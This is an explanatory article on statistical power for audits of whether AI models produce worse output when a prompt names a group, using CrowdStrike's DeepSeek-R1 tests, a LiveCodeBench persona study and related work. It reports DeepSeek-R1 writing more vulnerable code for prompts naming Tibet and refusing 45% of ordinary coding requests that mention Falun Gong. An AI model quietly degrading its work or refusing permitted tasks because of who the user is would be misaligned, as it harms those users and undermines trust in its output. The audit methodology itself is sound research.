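# Statistical power for detecting small drops in AI output quality when a prompt names a group

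## What a group audit tests, and two audits as running examples

A group audit checks whether an AI model does worse work when a request names a nationality, religion or political movement. The auditor picks a task unrelated to the group, such as writing code that stores passwords, and sends it to the model with and without a few words that name the group. For example, the auditor might add that the code is for a bank in Tibet, or that the user is a junior developer from India. If the answers are worse with the added words across many such tasks, the model has a group-conditioned drop, which is a fall in output quality caused by naming a group while the task stays the same.

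A person who receives one answer can't notice a drop like this. A developer, for example, never sees the program that a different description would have produced. The drop may also be slight, perhaps two or three extra failures in a hundred, and a language model's answers to the same prompt already vary between attempts. The auditor therefore needs enough trials to give the audit adequate power, which is the chance that it declares a drop when a drop of a stated size exists. An audit with low power will usually find no drop, whether or not one exists.

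### The audit in its simplest form

The basic unit is the task, which is one distinct problem, such as a programming exercise. For each task, the auditor writes a neutral prompt, which names no group, and a second prompt that is identical except that it names a group. The model answers both, and a fixed procedure scores each answer. For example, a program may run the code against hidden tests and record a pass or a fail, or a human or another model may grade the answer on a scale. Subtracting the group prompt's score from the neutral prompt's score gives the difference for that task, and the average difference over all tasks is the estimate of the drop. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the auditor may also draw several outputs, called repeats, from the same prompt.

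The two prompts should differ only in the group, which is hard to achieve. "For a bank in Tibet" adds a bank as well as Tibet. Even "in Tibet" adds words, and any extra words can change what a model writes.

*Identity or Prompt Noise* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit of this kind so far, shows that raw gaps between groups can be misleading. It examined 30.73 million Python programs that seven models wrote for 542 fixed tasks, with prompts that assigned the model a gender, a country or an occupation. One measure was how closely each program resembled a reference solution. In 12 of 14 combinations of model and task set, these scores spread out more between countries than between genders or occupations, because each country had fewer outputs and averages over fewer outputs vary more. The team tested the spread by shuffling the scores at random within each task 1,000 times,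 which removed any link between label and output. The typical spread between countries was no larger in the real data than in the shuffled data.

A tiny difference by occupation remained after this check (a median excess of 0.141 points on the similarity score, which measures likeness to the reference and is only weak evidence of quality). A difference by gender also remained, but when the researchers regrouped the same outputs by the noun in the prompt and ignored gender, they got almost as many significant results (6 of 14, compared with 7 of 14 for gender). With that design, they could not tell an effect of gender from an effect of wording.

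### Significance, power and the smallest drop an audit can find

Every audit has to estimate how large a gap would turn up if the group made no difference, and the shuffling test is one way to do this. Statisticians call the assumption of no difference the null hypothesis. In a group audit, the null hypothesis is that naming the group leaves average quality unchanged. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

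A hypothetical audit has 400 tasks, with output quality scored from 0 to 100. For each task, the auditor subtracts the score with the group named in the prompt from the score with a neutral prompt. These differences have a standard deviation of 20 points. The estimated drop is their average. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true drop, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks, or 20 / √400 = 1 point.

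Next the auditor needs a rule for declaring a drop. The significance level is the accepted chance of declaring a drop when there is none, usually 5%. Most audits look for changes in both directions, so they split the 5% between false drops and false rises. With a normal curve, the cut-off is then 1.96 standard errors, which is 1.96 points here. An estimate's z-score is the number of standard errors between it and zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a scale for interpreting z-scores. Chance alone produces a z-score beyond 1, in either direction, 32% of the time, so such a result is very weak evidence. A z-score beyond 5 occurs by chance less than once in a million times.

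The cut-off guards against false alarms. It does nothing to guarantee that the audit will catch a real drop. Suppose the true drop is exactly 1.96 points. The estimate will land above the true value about half the time and below it about half the time, so the audit misses the drop in half of all attempts. To catch it in 80% of attempts, the usual target for power, the true drop has to lie further out. On a normal curve, 80% of results fall above the point 0.842 standard errors below the centre. The centre must therefore sit 0.842 standard errors beyond the cut-off:

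minimum detectable effect = (1.960 + 0.842) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true drop that an audit would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. In the made-up audit it is 2.8 points. The normal curve gives the chances for other drops:

| True drop | Chance that the audit declares a drop |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5% |
| 1 point | 17% |
| 2 points | 52% |
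| 2.8 points | 80% |
| 4 points | 98% |

A model that loses one point when the prompt names the group would pass this audit about five times in six. The auditor could then truthfully write "we found no effect", but readers will probably take that to mean that naming the group doesn't lower the model's output quality.

An audit can detect effects smaller than the minimum detectable effect, but less reliably. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, makes this point but slightly overstates it, describing smaller effects as "more often missed than found". By the arithmetic above, this is true only of effects below about 70% of the minimum (1.96 divided by 2.80). Between that point and the minimum, an audit finds the effect more often than not.

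Researchers can get even this short formula wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a planned experiment on AI agents with a standard error of 3.0 to 3.5 points, which gives a minimum detectable effect of roughly 8 to 10 points. An earlier draft of the plan put the minimum detectable effect at 4 to 5 points, and the paper acknowledges that this figure does not follow from the formula. The mistake would have made the experiment look about twice as sensitive as it was.

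An auditor can also start with the size of drop that matters and calculate how many tasks are needed to detect it. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model evaluations, frames power as the question of how many items are needed to detect a gap of a given size at 80% power. It cites as its motivation a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that test sets of standard size in language research are too small for many of the effects that papers report as significant.

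### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known group audit comes from CrowdStrike, a US security firm. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reports the firm's tests of DeepSeek-R1, a large model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. CrowdStrike ran the open model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek may have added to its app or online service, so that any effect would come from the model itself.

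The analysts wrote 50 coding tasks across 10 areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. They began the prompt by telling the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and extended this sentence with a context ("for a cybersecurity company"), a geopolitical phrase ("based in Taiwan"), or both, giving 121 configurations in all. They sent every task under every configuration five times, for a total of 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 outputs per model. A second language model graded each output for security from 1 to 5, and a human checked the grader on 85 outputs.

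The analysts do not explain in the post why there were 121 configurations. Their list of phrases has 25 contexts and nine geopolitical endings, counting "none" in each, so combining every context with every ending would give 225. The total would be 121 if they combined the 12 contexts that name no organisation with all nine endings (108 configurations) and ran the 13 named organisations on their own. This is a guess from the arithmetic. If it is correct, each combination of a context and a region had one configuration and therefore 250 outputs, five for each of the 50 tasks.

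DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no trigger words, and in 27.2% when it described an industrial control system based in Tibet. The vulnerability rate, which rises as quality falls, increased by about 43%, although the company describes the increase as almost 50%. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while the Western models in the comparison almost always wrote the code.

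The prompt behind the 27.2% names both Tibet and an industrial control system, and the prompt behind the 19% names neither, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of naming Tibet. Press coverage from September 2025, when the Washington Post first reported the research, includes a figure for the control system alone. According to the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, requests for industrial control systems were the riskiest type, with flaws in 22.8% of answers, and the rate reached 42.1% when the Islamic State was to run the system. If the September and November figures come from the same test, which seems likely, then adding Tibet to an industrial control system raised the rate from 22.8% to 27.2%, an increase of 4.4 points, or about half of the 8.2-point gap in the November post. In a configuration with 250 outputs,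 that is an increase from 57 vulnerable programs to 68.

Some coverage blurred the groups together. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* attributes nearly twice as many flaws to code for the Islamic State, Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan alike. Only the Islamic State figure is close to double. The Washington Post described software for the other three as "somewhat more apt" to be of low quality.

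CrowdStrike states that several modifiers produced statistically significant deviations from the baseline, and mentions Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet. In the post, it doesn't name the test, report a p-value or standard error, or say how many outputs the 19% is based on. It also doesn't give the rate for an industrial control system based in the USA, although "based in the USA" was one of the endings. That rate would show how much of the rise comes from naming any place at all. The post gives a rate for only one of the 120 configurations with added words, so a reader cannot tell whether it was typical of the sensitive phrases or the worst of them.

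In a follow-up, the company asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community and, separately, for a football fan club. Every Uyghur version had severe security flaws, and the fan-club versions had milder ones. The company again did not report the number of attempts, and the two requests differ in more than the group they name, so this works better as an illustration than as a measurement.

None of this makes the finding false. It has continued to get attention, and in October 2026 CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* still cited the firm's warnings to American companies about Chinese models. The company is more careful about the cause of the drop than about its size. It admits that it lacks the information to explain the pattern, and says one possible explanation is that training for political conformity accidentally taught the model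 to respond badly to certain names. A group audit can establish that a drop exists, but other methods are needed to explain it.

### Eighteen user descriptions on LiveCodeBench

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, studied the same kind of question with a very different design. They took all 1,055 problems from a version of LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. The problems are puzzles with no social content. The researchers attached a description of the user to each problem, in the form "You are assisting a developer with this background", and varied the user's nationality (Brazil, India or Spain), gender (woman, man or non-binary) and experience (junior or senior). They compared the resulting 18 descriptions with one neutral prompt.

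Each model answered every problem once under each of the 19 prompts, for 20,045 outputs per model. The team settled on a single run after trying three runs per prompt style on 30 problems and seeing no substantial variation between runs. They also compared five ways of presenting the description and chose the one that most reliably drew out greetings, native-language text and similar signs that the model had noticed the user's background. They did this so that an effect would be visible if one existed, but the results therefore apply less well to products that mention a user's background less prominently.

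An output passed only if it succeeded on every hidden test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's model, passed on 67.58% of problems under the neutral prompt and on fewer under all 18 descriptions, with drops from 0.19 to 3.60 points. Eight of the drops had p-values below 0.05 when taken one at a time. After the researchers corrected for making 18 comparisons, one survived: the description of a junior, non-binary developer from India, with a pass rate of 63.98%. The neutral prompt alone succeeded on 78 problems and this description alone on 40, a net loss of 38 problems out of 1,055. (The test they used, McNemar's, rests on exactly these two counts.)

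A result of "lower under all 18" provides fewer than 18 independent pieces of evidence, because all 18 comparisons use the same neutral run as their baseline. If that run scored high by chance, all 18 comparisons would shift down together.

The paper's average drop is also slightly wrong. The text, the abstract and the bottom line of the results table all give 1.54 points. The 18 rows above it average 1.66 points, because their pass rates average 65.92%, not the 66.04% given in the text. The difference is little more than one problem per description and changes no conclusion, but 1.66 is the better figure for planning a new audit around the expected effect size.

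Other measures of quality showed different patterns from correctness. Gemini's code scored 2.1 to 9.7 points lower on a maintainability index under all 18 descriptions than under the neutral prompt, and every difference remained significant after correction. Seven descriptions led to significantly better coding-style scores than the neutral prompt. There were only 40 security warnings in the whole set, too few to compare. Gupta and colleagues treat maintainability as their firmest result, but they note that text in the user's native language could lengthen a program and so affect the index without making the code worse.

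They then repeated the exercise with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and correctness moved in the opposite direction. The neutral prompt had a pass rate of 36.68%, and all 18 descriptions beat it by 3.41 to 5.69 points, with each difference significant after correction. The maintainability differences disappeared. Part of the reversal may come from missing data, since the neutral prompt lost more outputs to length limits than any description did. The paper's discussion nevertheless has a heading to the effect that the results hold across model families. That is fair for remarks about nationality and for text in the user's native language, which both models produced often, but not for greetings, which appeared in 65.6% of Gemini's responses and 0.1% of GPT-OSS-120B's. It is also not fair for correctness, where the paper has evidence of a modest loss in one model and a larger gain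 in the other.

### A failed replication, and the question it leaves

CrowdStrike's audit used few tasks, many configurations and five repeats, while Gupta and colleagues used many tasks, fewer descriptions and no repeats. Neither publication includes a minimum detectable effect.

The gap matters when someone tries to repeat the work and finds no effect. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a forum post by gersonkroiz, reports a test of two of the trigger phrases and a control on 20 tasks, with five outputs each. It found no noticeable difference, and neither did a check on 282 samples from a separate security benchmark. The author acknowledges that the approach may be at fault. A commenter who looked at the data found that the grader had marked about 85% of the control outputs as vulnerable, which leaves little room for a trigger phrase to make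 things worse. Even without that problem, 100 outputs per phrase is a small sample for detecting a rise that may be only 8 points, or 4.

So the replication does not settle whether DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for Tibet, and it cannot until someone calculates how small a rise 100 outputs could have detected. The original test needs the same calculation for its 250 outputs per configuration. The LiveCodeBench audit needs it too, because seven descriptions had drops of 2.0 to 2.6 points that were significant on their own but not after correction. Without the calculation, a reader cannot tell whether those drops are noise or real drops that one output on each of 1,055 problems was too little to confirm.

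## Deciding how small a drop matters and how to express it

An audit is sensitive enough if its minimum detectable effect is no larger than the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest drop that would matter to a particular user, regulator or company that buys the model. An audit that can detect drops as small as 3 points is sensitive enough for a buyer who cares about drops of 5 points or more, but not for a regulator who cares about drops of 1 point.

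The auditor should set the smallest drop that matters before collecting any data. Once everyone has seen a 3-point drop, the model's developer can find reasons to set the threshold at 5 points, and a critic can find reasons to set it at 1.

The smallest effect of interest is a judgement about harm, while the effect an auditor expects is a forecast, usually based on earlier audits. *Sample Size Justification* (2023), an overview of how researchers justify the size of their studies, lists the two as separate considerations. Suppose an auditor expects the 8-point rise in vulnerable code that CrowdStrike reported and collects just enough outputs to detect it. The audit will probably miss a 3-point rise, even if a rise of that size would do harm.

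### Three ways to choose the threshold

One way to set the threshold is to start from the harm that a single bad answer does. Suppose a company spends $500 on average to find and repair a security flaw in generated code, and will tolerate an extra cost of $10 per request. Its threshold is 10/500, or 2 percentage points, which means one extra flaw in every 50 requests. *Benchmarks*, a guide to interpreting effect sizes, mentions cost-benefit analysis among the methods that psychologists have recently adopted for this purpose. With this method, the threshold can be stricter for code that handles medical records than for a football fan club's website. Its weakness is that the average cost of a flaw is very uncertain, because most flaws never cause any damage and a few cause enormous damage.

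An auditor can instead multiply the drop by the number of requests that name the group. If a model receives a million such requests a year, a drop of 0.1 percentage points means 1,000 extra failures. CrowdStrike appeals to volume when it argues that flaws in coding assistants matter because up to 90% of developers used such tools in 2025. This approach suits developers and regulators, who have to answer for the total harm. But outsiders rarely know how many requests name the group. Also, with enough requests any drop adds up to many failures, so the smallest drop that counts as important can become too small for any audit to detect. If about 20% of outputs fail, detecting a drop of 0.1 percentage points with 80% power takes roughly 2.5 million independent outputs for each version of the prompt.

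The gap between successive versions of a model is a more familiar yardstick. Suppose a new model writes secure code 81% of the time and its predecessor did so 78% of the time. If naming a group lowers the new model's rate by 3 points, people who name that group get code about as secure as the old model's. Buyers can understand this comparison, and the auditor can measure the gap by running both models on the same tasks. However, the gap has no direct connection to harm. It also depends on what the developer releases, so a company that improves its models quickly would get a looser threshold. Finally, the measured gap is only an estimate. With one output per model on 1,000 tasks, its standard error would be about 1.8 points if the two models' results were independent.

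Psychologists use a related method for subjective experiences. In *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, Anvari and Lakens compared changes in people's mood scores with their reports of whether they felt different, to find the smallest difference that people notice. An auditor could similarly ask reviewers whether one of two answers is noticeably worse. This would work for the clarity or tone of a text, but badly for security flaws, which do damage because people don't notice them.

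A panel of experts could also agree on the smallest drop that matters. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) tried a procedure for this with 57 memory researchers, and most could name a smallest effect of interest from the materials provided. That is encouraging, but experts may still name very different figures.

For most audits, harm per request is the best basis for the threshold because it is the only one of the three that starts from what happens to a user. The version gap is a useful check on whether that threshold is reasonable.

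### Expressing the same drop in different units

The choice of unit affects how large a drop sounds. CrowdStrike reported a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%. The table shows that rise in four ways, assuming 250 outputs on each side. The odds in the third row are the number of failures divided by the number of successes.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 27.2 − 19 | 8.2 points | 0.8 to 15.6 |
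| Ratio of rates | 27.2 / 19 | 1.43 | 1.03 to 1.98 |
| Odds ratio | (27.2 / 72.8) / (19 / 81) | 1.59 | 1.05 to 2.43 |
| Requests per extra failure | 100 / 8.2 | 12 | 6 to 118 |

A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated audits. The standard error of the difference is √(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) = 0.0375, or 3.75 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The calculation for the two ratios is similar but uses logarithms. All four intervals treat the outputs as independent, but each task supplied five repeats and both prompts used the same tasks, so the correct intervals could be wider or narrower.

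The "almost 50%" in CrowdStrike's post is the relative increase in the rate of vulnerable programs, which rose from 19% to 27.2%, or by about 43%. Someone who wanted to play it down could call it a rise of 8 percentage points, or say that the share of secure programs fell by only 10%, from 81% to 72.8%. All of these describe the same 20 or so extra vulnerable programs in 250. A percentage increase alone doesn't show the starting rate, since a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% is also an increase of 50%. The simplest remedy is to report both rates.

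The interval should be reported with either description, because the uncertainty matters more than the choice of wording. The interval for the increase runs from 3% to 98% in relative terms, and from less than 1 point to more than 15 points in absolute terms. The central estimate may also be too high, since statistically significant estimates from small samples tend to exaggerate the true effect.

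A reader can also compare the interval with the smallest effect of interest. If that effect were 5 points, these figures would be evidence of a rise, but not of one large enough to matter, because the interval includes values below 5. A minimum-effect test formalizes this comparison by testing whether an effect is larger than a size fixed in advance. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, a review of such tests, points out that their usefulness depends largely on how researchers justify that size. An equivalence test can use the same size as its margin and look for evidence that any difference is smaller.

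The odds ratio has one technical advantage over the ratio of rates, which is that it shows an equally strong effect whether the auditor counts vulnerable programs or secure ones. Switching from vulnerable to secure programs inverts the odds ratio, from 1.59 to 0.63, but changes the ratio of rates from a 43% increase to a 10% decrease. However, people often misread an odds ratio of 1.59 as "59% more likely", so it is a poor choice for the headline figure.

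Cliff's delta suits graded scores, such as the security grades from 1 to 5 in CrowdStrike's test. The auditor compares every output from the group prompt with every output from the neutral prompt. Cliff's delta is the share of these comparisons in which the group's output is worse, minus the share in which it is better. If the group's output is worse in 40% of comparisons, better in 30% and equal in the rest, delta is 0.10. Delta uses only the order of the grades, so the auditor doesn't have to assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how much worse an output is.

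### When a large sample makes a trivial gap significant

With 250 outputs on each side, even a rise of 8 points is barely significant. Very large samples create the opposite problem, because the standard error is so small that almost any gap is significant. The First Circuit's opinion in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a US appeals court case about drug testing, illustrates this with a coin that lands on tails in 50.1% of a million flips. The result is statistically significant, but the excess is only one flip in a thousand.

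*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) provides real examples. Rozado asked 20 language models to choose between two people for outcomes such as a promotion, a mortgage or an eviction. Each model saw the same pair of documents twice, with the gender or ethnicity labels swapped the second time, so neither group had better documents overall. The experiments measured choices rather than output quality, but the statistical problem is the same.

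When the outcome was unfavourable, such as a layoff, the models picked the man in 51.3% of 23,991 decisions. The z-score is about 4, yet Rozado calls the effect "mostly inconsequential". With 250 decisions, the same percentage would have had a z-score of 0.4, which is not statistically significant.

The ethnicity experiment shows how pooling can make a small difference statistically significant. For favourable outcomes, most individual models had no significant difference between Black, white, Asian and Hispanic candidates. When Rozado combined all the models' decisions, white candidates had a slightly lower selection rate, with a chi-square of 87.01 (p < 10⁻¹⁸). With four groups, chi-square needs to exceed only 7.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Chi-square grows in proportion to the sample if the percentages stay the same. A single model supplied about a twentieth of the decisions,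 so the same percentages in a sample of that size would give 4.35, which is too low to be significant. The difference disappeared when he removed the explicit ethnicity field and left only the names.

An auditor can tell little about the size of a gap from a tiny p-value, so they need to compare the gap and its interval with the threshold chosen beforehand.

### The dispute over fixed labels

Many researchers skip that comparison and attach a standard label to the effect. The best-known labels are small, medium and large, for which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed cut-offs. They allow rough comparisons between results on different scales and stop authors from choosing whichever adjective suits them. But *Benchmarks* argues that neither Cohen's cut-offs nor the typical effects in a field convey an effect's practical importance, so they are a poor basis for choosing the smallest effect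 of interest.

This objection has some force in group audits. By one common convention, software researchers call a Cliff's delta below 0.147 "negligible". For pass-or-fail results, delta equals the difference between the two failure rates. A model could therefore fail one extra request in seven whenever a prompt named a group, and the drop would still count as negligible, as would CrowdStrike's 8.2 points.

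Rozado describes the pooled ethnic disparity as "extremely small" because Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.035. This figure is easier to judge as a difference in selection rates. If all four ethnic groups appeared equally often and the whole disparity lay between white candidates and the other three groups, a V of 0.035 would correspond to a gap of 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on which of two common formulas he used. Many people would not call that extremely small in a decision about asylum or a mortgage.

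He also calls the models' preference for women in favourable outcomes "small". They chose the woman in 56.4% of cases and the man in 43.6%, so in a hundred such decisions, about 13 more women than men would get the promotion or the loan.

Another of his results helps to explain why a small drop against one group can be serious. Across the same favourable decisions, the models chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt 57.2% of the time, so order mattered about as much as gender. If an employer shuffles the order, the advantage goes to different people each time and roughly evens out over many decisions, whereas an effect of gender or nationality falls on the same people every time. A user who has to name the group in every request will therefore be affected by a small drop again and again. This argument assumes that the drop comes from the group and not just from the extra words in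 the prompt.

### How US employment law treats small disparities

US courts have argued over the same question in employment cases. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a practice that has a disparate impact, meaning that it harms one group more than others, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Courts distinguish statistical significance from practical significance, which usually concerns whether the disparity is large enough to matter.

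The four-fifths rule, from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, is the best-known test of whether a difference between groups is large enough to matter. The agencies have generally regarded a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as evidence of disparate impact. An employer who hires 14% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants fails the test, because 14 is only 70% of 20. Researchers have also applied the rule to AI, including in a study of game-based hiring assessments from the company Pymetrics (Stanford University, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the study found that combining positions into occupation groups masked adverse impact in individual positions. Pooling revealed a disparity in Rozado's data but hid disparities in the Pymetrics study, so an auditor should examine both pooled and separate results.

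The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on law, concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October the federal employment commission submitted for review a rule withdrawing the guidelines' interpretive parts. Disparate-impact liability comes from Title VII itself, so it would survive the withdrawal. Allen and Timko report in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* that four states have recently written this liability into their own laws.

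The Boston case shows why the four-fifths rule is a poor threshold for an audit. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black police officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine on a hair test, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones. The First Circuit noted that one could describe the gap in a typical year as one percentage point, or say that Black officers were five times more likely to test positive. The city argued that the disparity was too small to count under the four-fifths rule. The judges replied with a hypothetical department that fires 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white officers. The department passes because 82% of the Black officers and all of the white officers keep their jobs. If the rule is applied to firing rates instead, the department fails even if it fires only one Black officer and no white officers.

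DeepSeek-R1's results have the same problem. The rate of secure code for Tibet was 90% of the baseline rate, which passes the four-fifths test. If the auditor counts vulnerable code instead, the baseline rate is 70% of the rate for Tibet, which fails the test.

The First Circuit decided that plaintiffs don't have to prove practical significance at the first stage of a case. It weighed the opposing arguments, including that very small disparities are unlikely to reveal hidden intent and that attempts to remove them may backfire. But it found no principled way to say how large a disparity must be to matter, because that depends on what is at stake. For example, a small increase in a drug's mild side effects might be acceptable when the same increase in deaths would not be.

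Other courts disagree with the Boston ruling, which accepted a gap of about 1 point. In *Disparate Statistics* (2017), Tobia notes that another appeals court found a gap of 4.5 points trivial. He argues that no discriminatory impact is too small to count at the first stage of a case, and that size becomes relevant when the employer defends the practice as necessary for the business.

That division of labour suits group audits fairly well. An employer may have a good reason to use a test that produces a small disparity, but it is hard to think of one for a model to write worse code when the customer is in Tibet. The main argument for tolerating a small drop is therefore the time and money needed to find and fix it, along with the risk that retraining makes something else worse. These are reasons to set the threshold above zero, and the auditor can weigh them against the harm per request.

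## Scoring outputs: grader errors, refusals and missing results

Inaccurate scores can cause an audit to miss a drop that is large enough to matter. Most scoring errors make a real drop look smaller. Errors that depend on the group are more dangerous because they can create a false drop or hide a real one, and missing answers can do the same.

The common ways to score code differ in how noisy they are and in what they overlook:

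| Score | Main source of noise | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Time limits | Anything the tests don't run, including most security flaws |
| Static analysers (programs that scan code for known bad patterns) | False warnings | Flaws that match no rule |
| Human ratings | Disagreement between raters | Flaws that are hard to see by reading |
| Model graders | Misjudgements, and different verdicts on the same output | Flaws behind confident comments or a tidy style |

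Hidden tests are the least noisy grader, since the same program nearly always gets the same result. But in the LiveCodeBench audit by Gupta and colleagues, a correct program counted as a failure if it ran longer than six seconds. A program can also pass every test and still store passwords in plain text.

Static analysers are repeatable too, but their coverage is uneven. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, scanned 400 AI-written web applications and flagged 832 of the 7,553 warnings as probably false. One PHP analyser gave only four warnings across 60 applications, so an audit that relied on it would have almost no chance of finding a drop.

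The choice of score can reverse whether a prompt change appears to improve or worsen the output. When Andročec added a paragraph of security requirements to the prompt, severe warnings about the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but severe warnings about third-party packages rose from 198 to 344 because the tools installed more packages.

### What a pass mark throws away

On CrowdStrike's five-point scale, 1 means exceptionally secure and 5 means critically vulnerable. The company reported only the share of vulnerable programs and did not say which scores counted as vulnerable. If scores of 4 or more did, a program whose score worsens from 1 to 3, or from 4 to 5, would not change the reported share.

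Converting scores to pass or fail can discard much of the information about a small drop in quality. If the scores follow a normal curve and naming the group shifts the whole curve slightly, setting the pass mark at the middle discards 36% of the information about the shift. The auditor then needs 57% more outputs for the same power. Setting the pass mark so that only 20% of outputs fail discards about half the information, which roughly doubles the number of outputs needed. The loss is smaller if the original scores are on a five-point scale, because that scale is already coarse.

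A pass mark works better than an average score when the drop consists entirely of outputs that just cross the mark, for example between grades 3 and 4, because the average also includes a lot of irrelevant variation between the other grades. Either choice is defensible if the auditor makes it in advance. A five-point scale has four possible pass marks, so an auditor who picks one after seeing the results has four chances of a false alarm.

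### How grader error shrinks a drop

Two numbers describe a grader that sorts programs into vulnerable and secure. Its sensitivity is the share of vulnerable programs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of secure programs that it passes. If the true share of vulnerable programs is v, the grader flags some of them correctly and adds false alarms from the rest:

flagged share = v × sensitivity + (1 − v) × (1 − specificity)

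Collecting the terms in v gives:

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + v × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader is equally accurate for both prompts, the term (1 − specificity) is the same for each and cancels when the auditor subtracts one flagged share from the other:

observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The multiplier is called Youden's J. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.91, J is 0.82, and a true gap of 5 points shrinks to 4.1. The number of outputs needed is proportional to 1/J², so it rises by a factor of 1/0.82² = 1.49, an increase of about 50%. This calculation ignores the variance that false alarms add to the outcome. With that variance included, the increase in outputs needed is closer to 70% for true rates of 19% and 27.2%.

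A poor grader can hide almost all of a real difference, as may have happened in the failed replication by gersonkroiz. The grader there flagged about 85% of the control outputs. If only 19% were truly flawed and the grader caught all of those, it must also have flagged about 81% of the secure programs. J would then be about 0.19, and a true rise of 8.2 points would appear as a rise of about 1.5 points.

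### What 85 labels can show

CrowdStrike's grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89 on the 85 randomly selected outputs that one human annotator also scored. F1 combines the share of vulnerable programs that the grader flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The company calls the grader "reasonably reliable".

The 91% figure comes from 77 agreements and 8 disagreements. With so few labels, the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 95%. The 91% figure also measures agreement with only one person, who may have made mistakes too.

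The company doesn't report sensitivity and specificity, but its figures narrow the possible values. If the F1 score refers to the vulnerable class, as the wording suggests, the grader correctly flagged between 31 and 34 programs. J is then between 0.79 and 0.85, regardless of how many of the eight errors were false positives. Sampling error widens this range to roughly 0.68 to 0.93.

The division of the errors matters more for the rates themselves. The next table corrects the published rates of 19% and 27.2% on the assumption that the grader correctly flagged 32 programs:

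| The eight errors | Neutral prompt | Tibet prompt | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 4.6% | 14.3% | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| Four of each | 13.4% | 23.6% | 10.2 | 1.8 |
| All missed flaws | 23.8% | 34.0% | 10.2 | 1.4 |

The gap is close to 10 percentage points in every row, while the relative increase ranges from 43% to about 210%. The relative increase is therefore a bad summary when the grader's false-alarm rate is unknown.

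Correcting the gap doesn't restore the lost power, because dividing by J enlarges the standard error by the same factor. With J at 0.82, the gap grows from 8.2 to 10.0 points and its standard error from 3.75 to about 4.6, if the outputs are independent.

### Errors that depend on the group

All of this assumes that the grader treats both sets of outputs alike. Suppose that 20% of programs are vulnerable under both prompts, but the grader raises false alarms on 9% of secure programs from the neutral prompt and 14% of those from the group prompt. The audit will show a false rise of 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. A rise of about that size remains for Tibet when the comparison is with an industrial control system elsewhere. A grader that is more lenient towards the group would hide a real rise of the same size.

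Collecting more outputs makes this problem worse. Random grader error shrinks the measured gap but averages out over many outputs. The false 4 points remain while the standard error shrinks, so a large enough audit will show them with high confidence.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's reasoning than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen alone widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. Neither estimate's 95% interval came near the true difference.

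In mathematics, the grader's J did not differ significantly between the two models, yet its raw verdicts showed a gap of 4.6 points when the true gap was 0.3. So a check that finds no significant difference in grader accuracy may be too small to detect one. To detect a difference between false-alarm rates of 9% and 14% with 80% power, a human would have to label about 640 secure programs from each prompt.

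### Masking group names and testing the grader

A cheaper test needs no human labels. The auditor takes one output and has the model grade it twice, once with the original prompt and once with a prompt that names a different group. The output is identical, so any consistent difference in the scores comes from the grader. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) uses the same idea for other cues. It keeps a program unchanged and attaches a long note of self-justification to one copy.

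According to the review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical student texts different scores when a researcher attached different racial and class backgrounds. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels giving an author's age shifted the graders' verdicts, but labels giving gender or ethnicity had no consistent effect.

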